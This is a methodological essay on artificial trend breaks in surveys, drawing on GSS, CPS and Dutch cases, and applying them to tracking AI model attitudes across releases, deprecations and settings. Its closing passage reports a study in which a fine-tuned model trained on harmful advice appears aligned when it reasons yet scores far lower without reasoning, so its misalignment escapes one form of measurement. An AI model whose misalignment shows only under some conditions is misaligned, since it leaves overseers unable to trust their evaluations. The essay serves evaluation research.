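Correcting for the change of form adds sampling error. Suppose a survey interviews 1,500 people per round and estimates the correction from a single round, in which 750 people get the old form and 750 get the new one. A comparison between an earlier round on the old form and a later round on the new one then includes the sampling error of both rounds and of the correction. Its standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for two rounds on the same form. Adding more rounds before or after the change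 doesn't reduce the error from the correction, because every comparison between the two forms uses the same estimate.

The GSS avoided most of this noise when it changed how it classifies jobs. It has asked the same open questions about people's occupations since 1972, but the Census Bureau introduced new occupation codes around 1980. The GSS used the old codes through 1990 and the new ones from 1988, so the answers from three rounds are coded both ways. Researchers can use those rounds to count exactly how many people in each old category moved to each new one, without random differences between two halves of a sample affecting the comparison.

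In 1971, coders reclassified the 1955 Detroit interviews, creating the same kind of overlap after the fact. They could do this because the original answers still existed. For religion, the GSS avoided having to splice two series by adding finer codes that researchers can merge back into the old ones.

### A correction that was mostly wrong

The US Current Population Survey (CPS), which provides the national unemployment rate, had one of the most thorough overlaps of any survey, but its first correction was still wrong. *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) describes what happened.

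By the late 1980s parts of the questionnaire were out of date. If a respondent appeared to be a homemaker, for example, the interviewer was supposed to ask whether she had spent most of the past week "keeping house or something else". The government planned to switch in January 1994 to a new questionnaire that interviewers would fill in on laptop computers. To find out how the change would affect the results, it gave the new version to 12,000 extra households from July 1992 to December 1993, while the main survey of 60,000 households continued with the old one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the new version gave an unemployment rate 0.45 percentage points higher, which it rounded to half a point.

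In January 1994 the main survey adopted the new questionnaire, and the parallel survey switched to the old one until May. If the new questionnaire raised the measured unemployment rate, the parallel survey should then have produced the lower figure, but it still produced the higher one.

Some arithmetic shows why the swap was so informative. Let M be the effect of the new method and P the effect of anything else that was peculiar to the parallel survey. Then the gap between the parallel survey and the main survey should be

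before the swap: P + M

after the swap: P − M

M is half the difference between the two gaps, and P is half their sum. Polivka and Miller fitted a fuller version of this model to 20 months of data. They estimated M at 0.079 points, which is not significantly different from zero, and P at 0.41 points. These add up to the original half point, so most of what looked like an effect of the questionnaire came from the parallel survey.

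It isn't certain why the parallel survey found more unemployment. Its sample had a different design, and supervisors said its interviewers had fewer households to cover, so they had more time to pursue people who didn't respond at first. The model also assumes that each method had the same effect before and after the swap. Separate estimates based on payroll data and unemployment insurance claims also put the effect of the change at about 0.08 points, which supports the result. The initial estimates in Bureau of Labor Statistics (1994) now carry a note that some "were later found to be inaccurate".

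An overall figure can stay almost the same while its parts change a lot. The redesign hardly affected the measured overall unemployment rate, but it raised the rate for men aged 65 or over by 69 percent. It also increased the share of unemployed people classified as returning to the job market by almost eight percentage points, from about 25 percent, while other categories shrank. Researchers who want to track individual items as well as an overall score need a separate correction for each.

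Researchers also have to decide whether to correct the old figures by adding or multiplying. In the old survey, the unemployment rate for older men was 3.2 percent in 1993. Adding Polivka and Miller's 1.93 points gives 5.1 percent, and multiplying by their factor of 1.69 gives 5.4, so the choice makes little difference. In a year when the old rate was 6 percent, the two corrections would give 7.9 and 10.1 percent. Polivka and Miller recommend multiplying for comparisons over long periods, when levels vary more.

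### The same test with two models

Suppose researchers ask two releases of a model whether they agree with a statement, using an old and a new version of the item. The table shows two possible outcomes with invented figures.

| Percentage of answers that agree | Release A | Release B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old item | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| New item, constant form effect | 48 | 60 | +12 |
| New item, varying form effect | 48 | 52 | +4 |

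If the old item gives 40 and 52 percent for two releases and the new item gives 48 and 60, both items show the same rise, and the researchers can add eight points to all the old results. Multiplying the odds by 1.38 would work equally well here, since it also turns 40 percent into 48 and 52 percent into 60. The two corrections diverge near the ends of the scale. For a release that scored 92 percent on the old item, adding eight points gives 100 percent, while the odds correction gives 94.

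If the new item gives 48 and 52 percent, the form effect is eight points for release A and zero for release B, and no constant correction fits both. A sloped line would fit, but a straight line fits any two points, so testing it would take at least a third release. The old item also shows the model moving by twelve points, while the new item shows four. These figures don't show which is right, so the researchers should report two separate series.

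Researchers cannot tell these situations apart if only release A answers both items. In each case they would see 40 and 48 percent and calculate a correction of eight points, with no evidence that the same correction applies to other releases. To check that, they need at least two releases to answer both items, preferably releases that differ as much as the ones they want to compare.

This test is much easier to run on models than on people. Researchers don't need to divide a sample, because the same release can answer both versions in separate requests, with no memory of the other. They can also repeat each item thousands of times. With 10,000 independent answers per release and version, the standard error of the change in the form effect falls to one point. But repeating one item doesn't show whether other items behave the same way.

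Researchers can repeat the CPS mistake with models. If they ran the old version of the questions last spring and run the new one today through different software, any difference in the answers could come from the software or something else that changed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues collected answers to the original and reworded Political Compass questions in separate sessions, so something other than the wording may have affected their comparison. It is safer to send both versions in the same period, with the same settings and in random order.

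The evidence so far, including the French Political Compass scores, suggests that form effects often differ between models. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes in form. They asked five models to choose between two options as part of a task, and collected more than 1.2 million choices. For example, a model might have to decide which of two countries has better "vibes" while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all.

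For each model, the researchers made 60 comparisons, testing every pair of contexts on six questions about countries. Llama-3.1-8B showed significant differences in 15 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33. These counts are only a rough guide to effect size, but they suggest that a correction estimated on Llama would not suit Claude. But all five models leaned further towards countries of the Global South in the video script, and further towards the Global North without a task, than they did on average. So a researcher may be able to predict the direction of a form effect in a new model even when its size is uncertain.

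### Rewording the questions about lives

The exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues have also been tested this way. In one question, for example, the model chooses whether it would prefer a number of people from Japan or a number of people from the United States to survive a terminal illness. The question doesn't specify what happens to the Americans if the model chooses the Japanese.

An informal replication with the published code added that information. Each option now stated who would survive and who would die. These are GPT-4o's exchange rates under the two wordings:

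| GPT-4o's fitted exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the ratios moved much closer to one. According to the replication, the rankings may stay the same when the framing changes, but the sizes of the ratios do not.

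The study's first author replied that the two wordings are different questions. The original was meant to measure how good each piece of news would be compared with a baseline, and the outcomes were not meant to be mutually exclusive. The first author conceded that the paper should have made this clearer, and added that the ratios had hardly changed when the researchers inserted the phrase "who would otherwise die", but had also come much closer to one when the model could reason before answering.

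The reply explains the difference but weakens the most alarming reading of the result. If the question is about news, a preference for one outcome may reflect what the news implies about the world. In an example from the same exchange, news that an American has survived malaria might be bad, because it suggests malaria has reached the United States. A model that ranked this news below news of a Nigerian's survival would not necessarily value American lives less. The reworded version is closer to the question most readers thought the model had answered, though the choice is still hypothetical.

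A trend series could use a conversion between the two wordings, but the one that fits the national ratios fits the religious ones less well. Raising each of the original national ratios to the power of 0.3 happens to reproduce the new ones, 1.7 and 1.2. For the religious groups, the same rule gives 1.7 and 1.15, while the replication found 1.4 and 1.3. The estimates came without margins of error, so the mismatch could be noise, and they describe only one model. A researcher who compared a 2025 release on the original wording with a 2026 release on the new one could easily mistake the effect of the rewording for a fall in bias.

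Trhlik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sizes in broader tests with 50 outcomes. The general order of the categories held up when the task changed, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A ratio of ten to one in one context could typically be about four to one or 25 to one in another. Any series of exchange rates therefore needs fixed wording and context. If either changes, researchers need to run the old and new versions together on several releases before comparing the numbers.

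### Questioning old releases again

Researchers can give a new question to old models as long as those releases remain available. They can't do this with the public of 1974, and the Cowan team's new abortion items therefore have no history before 2018. If all the earlier releases can answer the new instrument, researchers can rebuild the whole series instead of splicing it, and a new item can have a history within a day.

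Researchers can run old and new commercial models side by side only for a short time. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose full name includes the date 29 September 2025, on 30 November 2026, and will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. It acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. OpenAI generally gives at least six months' notice for its main models and three months for specialised variants, but may withdraw preview models after about two weeks.

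Google can turn a retired model's name into an alias for a newer model. Since 8 October 2026, it has automatically redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a researcher who tried to question the older model again would get the newer model's answers and no error message.

A company can keep a model's weights without keeping the model available. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* commits the company to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. Anthropic could therefore reopen an old model for research, but the commitment doesn't give outsiders a right to use one. Claude Opus 3 was retired in January 2026, but researchers can still request access to it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company makes no such promise for other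 models. OpenAI's deprecation policy says dedicated capacity may be available after a shutdown in some cases, but it contains no commitment to preserve weights. Researchers can download and keep copies of open-weight models, so a series that includes a few of them will always have some old respondents.

The old instrument may also stop working on new releases. For example, many studies fix the temperature, but Anthropic removed this setting from its newest interface in October 2026, and on earlier versions its recent models reject any value except the default. An instrument that used a temperature of zero can't run on those models. Researchers can measure the effect of the change by asking the same items at zero and at the default on an older release that accepts both. They have to do this before the older release is retired, and on more than one model if they want to know whether the effect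 is constant across models.

It therefore makes sense to treat each model's retirement notice as a deadline for running the old and new versions of the instrument side by side. Before the model shuts down, researchers can give it the current version one last time, along with any new version they are considering, and save every answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models in the rewording test, shut down on 14 January 2027. Until then, anyone can ask them and a newer model the questions about lives in both wordings to see whether the rewording shrinks the ratios equally in each.

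## Finding trend breaks that the survey itself caused

An overlap only helps with changes that researchers have planned. Other changes to the survey are side effects of something else, and researchers first notice them when a figure looks wrong. They then have to work out whether the respondents changed or the survey did. A jump caused by the survey is called an *artificial trend break*.

### The fall in happiness in 1985

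The GSS asks people in every round whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. From 1973 to 1984, the share who said "very happy" stayed between 31 and 38 percent. Then it fell from 34.7 percent in 1984 to 28.6 percent in 1985. The share of married people who called their marriage very happy fell even more, from 65.6 to 56.5 percent.

Smith (1985), in *Unhappiness on the 1985 GSS*, began by noting that the fall was the largest change the survey had ever recorded on either question, and the largest on any variable between the 1984 and 1985 rounds. Most attitudes in the GSS move slowly, so a change this big was a reason to check the questionnaire before looking for a cause in American life.

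The order of the questions had changed, though their wording had not. From 1973 to 1984, people rated their satisfaction with their community, hobbies, family, friends and health, then their marriage, if they had one, and then their happiness in general. In 1985 the GSS dropped the five satisfaction questions to make room for a module on social networks. People now rated their marriage right after saying whether they found life exciting, routine or dull. Smith suspected a *context effect*, a change in answers caused by the questions or text that come before an item.

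In an earlier case, the share of people who said they were very happy rose from 30.3 percent in 1972 to 35.9 percent in 1973, when the GSS first asked about marriage directly before general happiness. Most people rate their marriage highly, so the marriage question probably brings happier memories to mind. In a 1980 experiment, married people were 7.4 points more likely to say they were very happy if they had rated their marriage first. Across the whole sample, this effect comes to 5.3 points, almost all of the 1973 rise.

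Before blaming the questionnaire again, Smith tested whether known causes could explain the fall. James A. Davis had shown that changes in happiness between 1973 and 1982 followed how many people were married and whether people's finances had recently improved or worsened. Smith extended this model to 1984 and it still worked, but it explained none of the fall between 1984 and 1985.

Something new could still have made Americans unhappy, so Smith compared happiness with a related item, satisfaction with personal finances. From 1973 to 1984, the share of people satisfied with their finances averaged 3.8 points below the share who were very happy. In 1985 it was 1.2 points higher. The only other year it was higher was 1972, when the survey also lacked the five satisfaction questions. If the usual gap had held in 1985, 33.6 percent of people would have been very happy, only 1.1 points below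 the year before. This estimate is rough, because the gap ranged from 0.3 to 6.8 points between 1973 and 1984.

The last step was an experiment in the 1986 round. A random half of the sample answered the satisfaction questions before the happiness questions, as in the years up to 1984, and the other half answered them after.

| Share answering "very happy", 1986 | Satisfaction questions first | Satisfaction questions later | Difference |
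|---|---|---|---|
| General happiness | 34.6% | 30.0% | −4.6 |
| Marital happiness | 65.7% | 60.7% | −5.0 |

General happiness in 1985 was 4.4 points below the 1982–84 average. The effect of question order is close to that size, and Smith concludes that it explains the fall. The close match is partly luck, because the estimate is imprecise. The one-sided p-value was 0.04, which implies a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to ten points. But the half of respondents who had the old order gave almost exactly the 1984 result, which is strong evidence against a lasting fall in happiness.

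The marriage question is less clear. Its order effect was not statistically significant, and even if it is real, it leaves 2.6 to 3.0 points of the 1985 fall unexplained. Smith suggests either that there was another context effect, probably involving the question about whether life is exciting, or that marriages really were slightly less happy that year. The unexplained part of the fall is not significant either, so it may be due to chance.

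The estimated effects also add up to more than the observed rise. The 1973 questionnaire introduced both the marriage question and the five satisfaction questions. If these raised happiness by 5.3 and 4.6 points respectively, the total rise should have been about ten points, but it was 5.6. The effects may overlap, or the estimates may be too high. Either way, an analyst who added both corrections to the 1972 figure would create a new artificial break.

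Researchers who see a similar jump between two AI releases can follow the same steps. If the suspect release is still available, they can retest that same model using the old question order, whereas Smith had to test new people a year later.

### Searching hundreds of questions

Smaller context effects could have distorted other trends without anyone noticing. The GSS could not keep its question order fixed, because until 1988 most questions appeared in only two of every three rounds. The same mix of questions returned only three rounds later.

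Before 1988, the GSS left questions out of a third of its rounds. In 1988 it began leaving them out for a third of the respondents instead. It divided the sample at random into three groups and gave each group its own version of the questionnaire, called a ballot. The ballots roughly reproduced the question orders of earlier rounds. Ballot A, for example, resembled the 1982 and 1985 questionnaires. If answers differed between ballots in 1988, the same difference in question order had probably distorted the trend across the earlier rounds.

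Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, compared the ballots on every available variable.

| | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Variables tested | 502 | 442 |
| Significant results expected from chance alone | 25 | 22 |
| Significant, assuming a simple random sample | 45 (9.0%) | 36 (8.1%) |
| Significant after adjusting for the sample design | 14 (2.8%) | 14 (3.2%) |

The adjustment accounts for the design effect. Neighbours in a cluster tend to resemble each other, so Smith assumed that 1,500 interviews are about as informative as 1,000 from a simple random sample. Smith therefore multiplied chi-square, the usual measure of how far two sets of answers differ, by 0.667. For a yes-or-no question on two ballots, the adjusted chi-square has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5 percent level, which means the unadjusted value has to exceed 5.76. Chance alone would produce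 a value that high in only 1.6 percent of simple random samples.

In 1988, 144 of the variables served as a control group because their context was practically the same on every ballot. They came either at the start or after a long run of identical questions. Without the adjustment, 8.3 percent of them differed significantly between ballots, compared with 9.2 percent of the variables whose context did vary. Question order can't explain the differences in the control group, since the order there was the same. After the adjustment, one of the 144 remained significant, compared with 13 of the other 358. The adjustment may even have been too strict, since a correct test should flag about 5 percent of variables when there are no real differences.

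Smith examined each significant result, even though there were few enough that chance could have explained them all. Six candidates from earlier rounds brought the total to 29 separate questions. To count as real, a difference generally had to go in the same direction in 1988, in 1989 and in the 1982–87 rounds, and the preceding questions had to contain a plausible cause. Smith judged 11 or 12 of the differences to be real, two to be uncertain and 15 to be due to chance.

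The question about trust in other people passed, because the gap between ballots recurred across years and the lower figure always came after questions about crime. In 1988, 34.6 percent of respondents on one ballot said that most people can be trusted, compared with 43.3 percent on another. The question about school busing failed, because support was eight points higher on ballot A than on ballot B in 1988 but two points lower in 1989. A question about whether people had ever tried to convert someone to Christ also failed, because 43 percent said they had on one ballot and 52 percent on another, although the 28 questions before it were identical.

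For a few items, Smith could also test the proposed explanation. People had less confidence in banks after answering questions about their own finances. If the earlier questions caused this, confidence should have depended more on people's finances when those questions came first, and it did. Thirty percent of those who were better off had a great deal of confidence in banks, compared with 20 percent of those who were worse off. On the ballot without the earlier questions, the figures were 18 and 21 percent.

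The 12 probable effects averaged 7.5 points, and the largest, on trust, was 11.0. Most involved broad questions that few people have a ready answer to, such as whether people are helpful or life is satisfying. Background questions, such as age and marital status, were not affected. Smith estimates that an unexpected context effect occurs about once in every 40 to 60 questions. The real rate is probably higher, because the GSS kept related questions in the same order on every ballot, and these are the most likely to influence each other. Each ballot also had only about 500 respondents a year, so a difference had to be about 7.6 points to pass the adjusted test. A search of one year's data would usually have missed an effect as large as the one on happiness.

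### The problem of many comparisons

If researchers test 20 items that have not changed, each at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. With 500 items, they should expect about 25 false alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. In *Quality procedures for survey transitions*, van den Brakel, Smith and Compton (2008) give an example from a Dutch survey about the police. They used a national correction to predict the results of a new survey in 25 regions, and one region differed from its prediction by 10.2 points, or 2.08 standard errors. This would be significant in a single test, but the Bonferroni threshold for 25 tests is about 3.1 standard errors, so the region gives no reason to doubt the national correction. Holm's method is slightly more powerful. It compares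 the smallest p-value with 0.05/25, the next smallest with 0.05/24 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Such corrections make real effects harder to find. A Bonferroni correction for Smith's 502 variables would have required a difference of about 15 points, which is larger than any of the 12 effects Smith judged to be real. Checking whether a difference recurs in new data, as Smith did, misses far fewer real effects.

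Survey items are easy to repeat with AI models. Suppose researchers compare two releases on 500 items and find 25 significant shifts. They can ask those 25 items again and keep only the ones that shift significantly in the same direction. If nothing had really changed, fewer than one would remain on average. However, repeating the items removes only random noise. If the two releases answered under different instructions, the differences this caused would appear in every repeat.

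Paraphrases create the same problem as clusters of neighbours. If each question has m paraphrases and their answers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent questions. With six paraphrases and a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, the same as Smith's adjustment. Analysts who count every paraphrase as a separate question will therefore find too many significant shifts.

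### The move to the web in 2021

The GSS changed one part of its questionnaire in 1985, an ordinary year, but in 2021 it changed almost everything about how it reached people, during a pandemic that could itself have changed their views.

NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2021) lists what changed in the 2021 survey. Interviewers had always visited people at home, but in 2021 a letter invited people to fill in a web form, with the telephone as a backup. The response rate fell from well above 50 percent to 17.4 percent. Interviewers used to list everyone in a household and choose one adult at random, whereas the letter asked for the adult with the most recent birthday. Interviewers could also record "don't know" for any question, but the web form did not offer this option for opinion questions. Some wording also changed because the web form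 had no interviewer to refer to.

NORC warned users about comparisons with earlier rounds and weighted the answers to match census figures for education, sex, age, region, race and ethnicity. This weighting corrects for a missing group only if these characteristics identify it.

Measures of religious belief and practice had been declining gradually, and then they "fell off a cliff", as the sociologist Michael Hout told Christian Today in *Did faith fall off a cliff during COVID?* Schnabel, Bock and Hout (2024) argue in *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious* that the sudden drop was a false impression, because the most religious people were missing from the web survey.

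This effect can be large. Suppose 30 percent of adults attend services every week, and they are half as likely as everyone else to answer the survey. Weekly attenders will then make up 0.15/(0.15 + 0.70), or 18 percent, of respondents, so the measured rate falls by 12 points even though attendance hasn't changed.

People may also answer differently when there is no interviewer. Pew Research Center (2021) found that respondents in its online panel were consistently less religious than those in its telephone surveys, with a much lower share of regular churchgoers. It names the absence of an interviewer as one possible cause. A move to the web could therefore produce a sudden drop in the GSS without any change in religious life, but Pew's findings don't show how much of the 2021 drop was real.

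In 2022, the GSS ran an experiment to study the effect of the new methods. It randomly assigned households to start with an interviewer's visit or an invitation to the web survey, and offered the other method to those who did not respond. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups on 177 attitude questions with 614 answer options.

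| | Interview first | Web first |
|---|---|---|
| Completed surveys | 1,540 | 2,004 |
| Weighted response rate | 49.9% | 50.8% |
| Answered on the web | 28% | 60% |
| Answered in an interview at home | 62% | 31% |

Among people who answered by the first method offered, 30 percent of the answer options differed significantly between the groups, and the web respondents were more often white, married and college-educated. Among all respondents, fewer than 4 percent differed significantly, which is no more than chance would produce. A survey that stopped after the first method would have produced different results depending on which method it used.

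The experiment shows that the order of the two methods matters little as long as the survey uses both. It is much weaker evidence that people give the same answers on the web as to an interviewer. Web respondents made up 60 percent of one group and 28 percent of the other, so if answering on the web changed a result by five points, the groups would differ by only 1.6 points (0.32 × 5), about one standard error. Weighting probably reduces this difference further, because the survey followed up only about a fifth of the nonrespondents in the web-first group, and each of those interviews represents several households.

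No one repeated the old interview-only design at full scale in 2022 either. NORC describes the mixed design as a bridge between the old interviews and the 2021 web survey, but it can't replace an overlap with the series up to 2018. According to NORC's *What's New in 2022*, the effect of the mode varies in size and direction between questions, and neither mode is the correct one. A single correction for the whole survey would therefore be wrong for many items. NORC postponed producing fully harmonised trends until more researchers had studied the data.

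The 2024 round repeated the experiment, as NORC's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section (Release 3a)* explains. The data entry for *modesequence* lists 1,511 respondents in the interview-first group and 1,798 in the web-first group. With two rounds, researchers can check whether the differences between the groups are stable, but they still can't treat the new rounds as a simple continuation of the old ones.

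### Estimating a break from the series alone

When there was neither an experiment nor an overlap, analysts can try to estimate the break from the shape of the series. Van den Brakel and colleagues use a level-shift model, which in its simplest form is

y(t) = L(t) + β·1[t ≥ T] + e(t)

Here y(t) is the survey's result at time t, L(t) is the underlying trend and e(t) is noise. The term 1[t ≥ T] equals 0 before the new method begins at time T and 1 from then on, so β is the size of the artificial break. In the smooth version of the model, the trend changes each period by its current slope, which itself changes only gradually. A computer finds the trend and β that together best fit all the results.

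Suppose agreement with a statement was 40, 41, 42 and 43 percent in four rounds, then 49, 50 and 51 percent in three more with a new instrument. If the old trend had continued, the fifth figure would have been 44, so the estimate of β is 5. But the figures would be the same if opinion had jumped by five points and the new instrument had no effect. In general, an analyst can add any amount to L(t) from time T onwards, subtract it from β, and fit the data equally well, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the trend is smooth.

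An overlap removes the need for this assumption. If both instruments are in use at time T, the old one gives L(T) plus noise and the new one gives L(T) + β plus noise. Subtracting the old result from the new one leaves β plus noise, even if the trend has just jumped. In the Dutch police survey, the old version gave a satisfaction rate 9.4 points higher than the new one in 2005 and 8.3 points higher in 2006. The difference between these two gaps is within the margin of error, which supports the assumption that β is constant.

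The Dutch crime statistics had no such protection. Budget cuts had already ended the old survey of crime victims when Statistics Netherlands introduced a new one in 2005. Reported offences rose sharply while the government was trying to reduce crime. Under the level-shift model, most of the rise came from the new survey, but the estimates were unstable. The estimated break in property offences was 2.5 per hundred people with data up to 2006, and 3.4 with one more year of data. Van den Brakel and colleagues think question order was an important cause. In the new survey, questions about feeling unsafe and about neighbourhood problems came before those about crimes, and a similar change had raised reported offences in an American experiment.

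*Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) explains why such estimates take so long to settle. With only one result from the new method, β can absorb any gap between that result and the old trend, so the result can't be used to measure real change. More data doesn't always solve the problem. In a simulation of the Australian labour force survey, the target standard error for the break in unemployment was 0.9 percent. Without an overlap, the standard error never fell below about 1.2 percent, but with an 18-month overlap, in which the new survey had half the usual sample, it reached the target nine months after the switch.

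They also warn that the method fails if the switch coincides with a real shock, such as the start of the global financial crisis. The GSS had this problem in 2021. A level-shift model would count any sudden effect of the pandemic as an effect of the web survey.

A related series that kept its old method can help show whether a break is real, as satisfaction with finances did for Smith. For example, analysts could check a jump in a survey's unemployment rate against the number of people claiming unemployment benefits. This works only as long as the things the two series measure keep moving together.

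### Why model releases need an overlap

It is often reasonable to assume that a human population's average views change smoothly. An average over millions of adults rarely moves far in a year, because most of them keep their views and only a few leave or join the population. A series of AI releases has no similar source of continuity. A developer can change the training data, the training method or the intended behaviour between releases, which may cause a large, real jump in the results.

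The French scores on the Political Compass show how badly the level-shift model could fail. They fell by almost six points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o because the two models gave very different answers to the same statements. If the researchers had introduced a new questionnaire with GPT-4o, an analyst who assumed a smooth trend would have attributed most of that fall to the questionnaire and subtracted it.

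Series of releases are also short. Three or four results before a change and one or two after it give little evidence of how much results normally move between releases. If the researchers update the instrument for every new release, each result has its own β, and more data will not separate changes in the model from changes in the instrument.

But a single release with fixed weights satisfies the assumption better than any human population, because its underlying L doesn't change. If researchers run the old and new instruments on it under the same conditions, the difference between the results is β for that release, plus noise. If they changed the instrument and no earlier release is still available, they can run the old instrument on the new release, provided they kept a working copy. If they have neither an earlier release nor a working copy of the old instrument, they should end the old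 series, start a new one, and leave the change between the two unestimated.

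## Hidden changes that can break a series on AI models

Researchers can send a model the same questions every month and still record a shift unrelated to a new release. The provider may have altered the model without renaming it. The researchers may have started using a new default setting, a different system prompt or a new judge model. These changes are easy to miss because the questions stay the same.

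### Updates behind an unchanged name

A provider can replace the model behind an alias at any time, and the effect can be large. Kaplan cites an audit that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to catch such changes. It prompts models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, and records how often they refuse. It uses a fixed version of each page, so later edits can't affect the series. The system checks OpenAI's moderation filter every week and the language models every two weeks, because a full round takes about ten days.

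Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise, so a fault in the pages or the shared software is unlikely. But each topic has only about ten pages, and the system sends each page once per round, so the rise amounts to about four pages. If four pages switch at random, all four will change in the same direction one time in eight, and with 421 topics this will happen in at least one.

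The evidence on abortion is better. GPT-5's refusal rate for this category rose from 0 to 20 percent in the week of 2 September, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent soon afterwards. Dai and colleagues then sent each of four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times.

| Page | In the regular series | Open refusals in 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
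| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 |

If GPT-4.1 had always refused the "Abortion" page 88 percent of the time, the page would have had only a 12 percent chance of being accepted in any one earlier round. This suggests a real change, though its size is unknown because no requests were repeated before the spike. A single request can be misleading. The series had counted the page in the third row as accepted, although the model refuses it three times out of four. Repeating every request would cost $150 to $210 per round on GPT-5. Repeating only the items whose results changed, along with a few whose results did not, would cost much less.

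A result can disappear even under a dated model name, which refers to one fixed version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports such a case. In the experiment, an AI agent chose among 11 answering strategies, such as "step by step", and GPT-4o judged the answers. After each judgment, the agent gave the chosen strategy more or less weight. Liu measured how much the agent's final weights on one kind of task changed when it had first been trained on another kind. A score of 0 means no difference.

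In May 2026, the model named gpt-4o-2024-08-06 had an average score of 1.18 over eight runs. In June, under the same protocol and model name, the score was exactly 0 in all eight runs. Liu concludes that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation.

The data suggest that the effect disappeared because of the reseller Liu used to reach GPT-4o, which may have passed the requests to another model or returned errors. On 27 June the effect came back through a different reseller, with average scores of about 1.0 to 1.25. A model update would explain both results only if OpenAI changed a supposedly fixed model and then changed it back within weeks, or if the two resellers offered different versions under one name.

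The exact zeros also make a technical fault a more likely explanation than an update. The agent picks strategies at random and every verdict changes the weights, so even a judge that chose winners at random would produce some difference between two training histories. Zeros in every run suggest that the verdicts never reached the agent, perhaps because requests failed or the software couldn't read the replies. Liu excluded another GPT-4o result of exactly zero as a data artefact.

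Researchers can separate these explanations by using the provider's own service and by running the same script on an open model whose weights they store themselves. If the open model's results also change, the cause is in the software or the servers. Small differences of this kind are normal. Kaplan found that one unmodified model's results differed by up to about three percentage points between server instances.

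### Reasoning and sampling settings

For a model, the nearest equivalents of a survey's mode are whether it reasons before it answers and how the software picks each word. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, varied both when putting 143 WVS questions to four small open models. The models either gave a number straight away or explained their reasoning first. The software either always took the most likely next word (greedy decoding) or drew at random from the likely words (sampling).

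The table gives the mean squared difference between each model's answers and the American averages, with every answer scale converted to run from 0 to 1. The same measure is 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

| | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
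| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Mistral with reasoning looks like a fairly typical Western population when the software samples its answers. With greedy decoding, the same weights produce answers that differ from Americans' answers much more than Germans' answers differ from Iranians'. The square roots of the two distances give a typical gap of 15 percent of the scale with sampling and 43 percent with greedy decoding.

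No single correction for reasoning would work here. When the software samples, reasoning before answering moves Mistral closer to the American averages and EuroLLM further away. Greedy decoding reverses both effects. A researcher whose new software changes the default for either reasoning or sampling therefore needs to run the old and new settings side by side on each model.

Keeping the setting fixed avoids a false shift but can hide a real one. Kaplan fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples, in this case 6,000 answers to medical questions. Some versions were trained only on correct advice, while for others a chosen share of the advice was subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked every version the questions about declining extra resources and access, with reasoning on and off. The table shows the change in aligned answers, in percentage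 points, compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

When three-quarters of its training was harmful, the model looked unchanged if it could reason but scored 30 points lower on alignment if it could not. Measurements of its internal activity were consistent with the lower score, shifting 71 percent as far on the trait closest to these questions as they did in the model whose training was entirely harmful.

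The reasoning model gave aligned answers about 97 percent of the time before the harmful training, so a ceiling effect could explain part of this result, but not all of it. With reasoning off, the training cut the odds of an aligned answer from 7.2 to 1.3, a factor of about 5.3. If the reasoning model's odds had fallen by the same factor, its rate of aligned answers would have dropped from 97 to about 84 percent, which the test could easily have detected.

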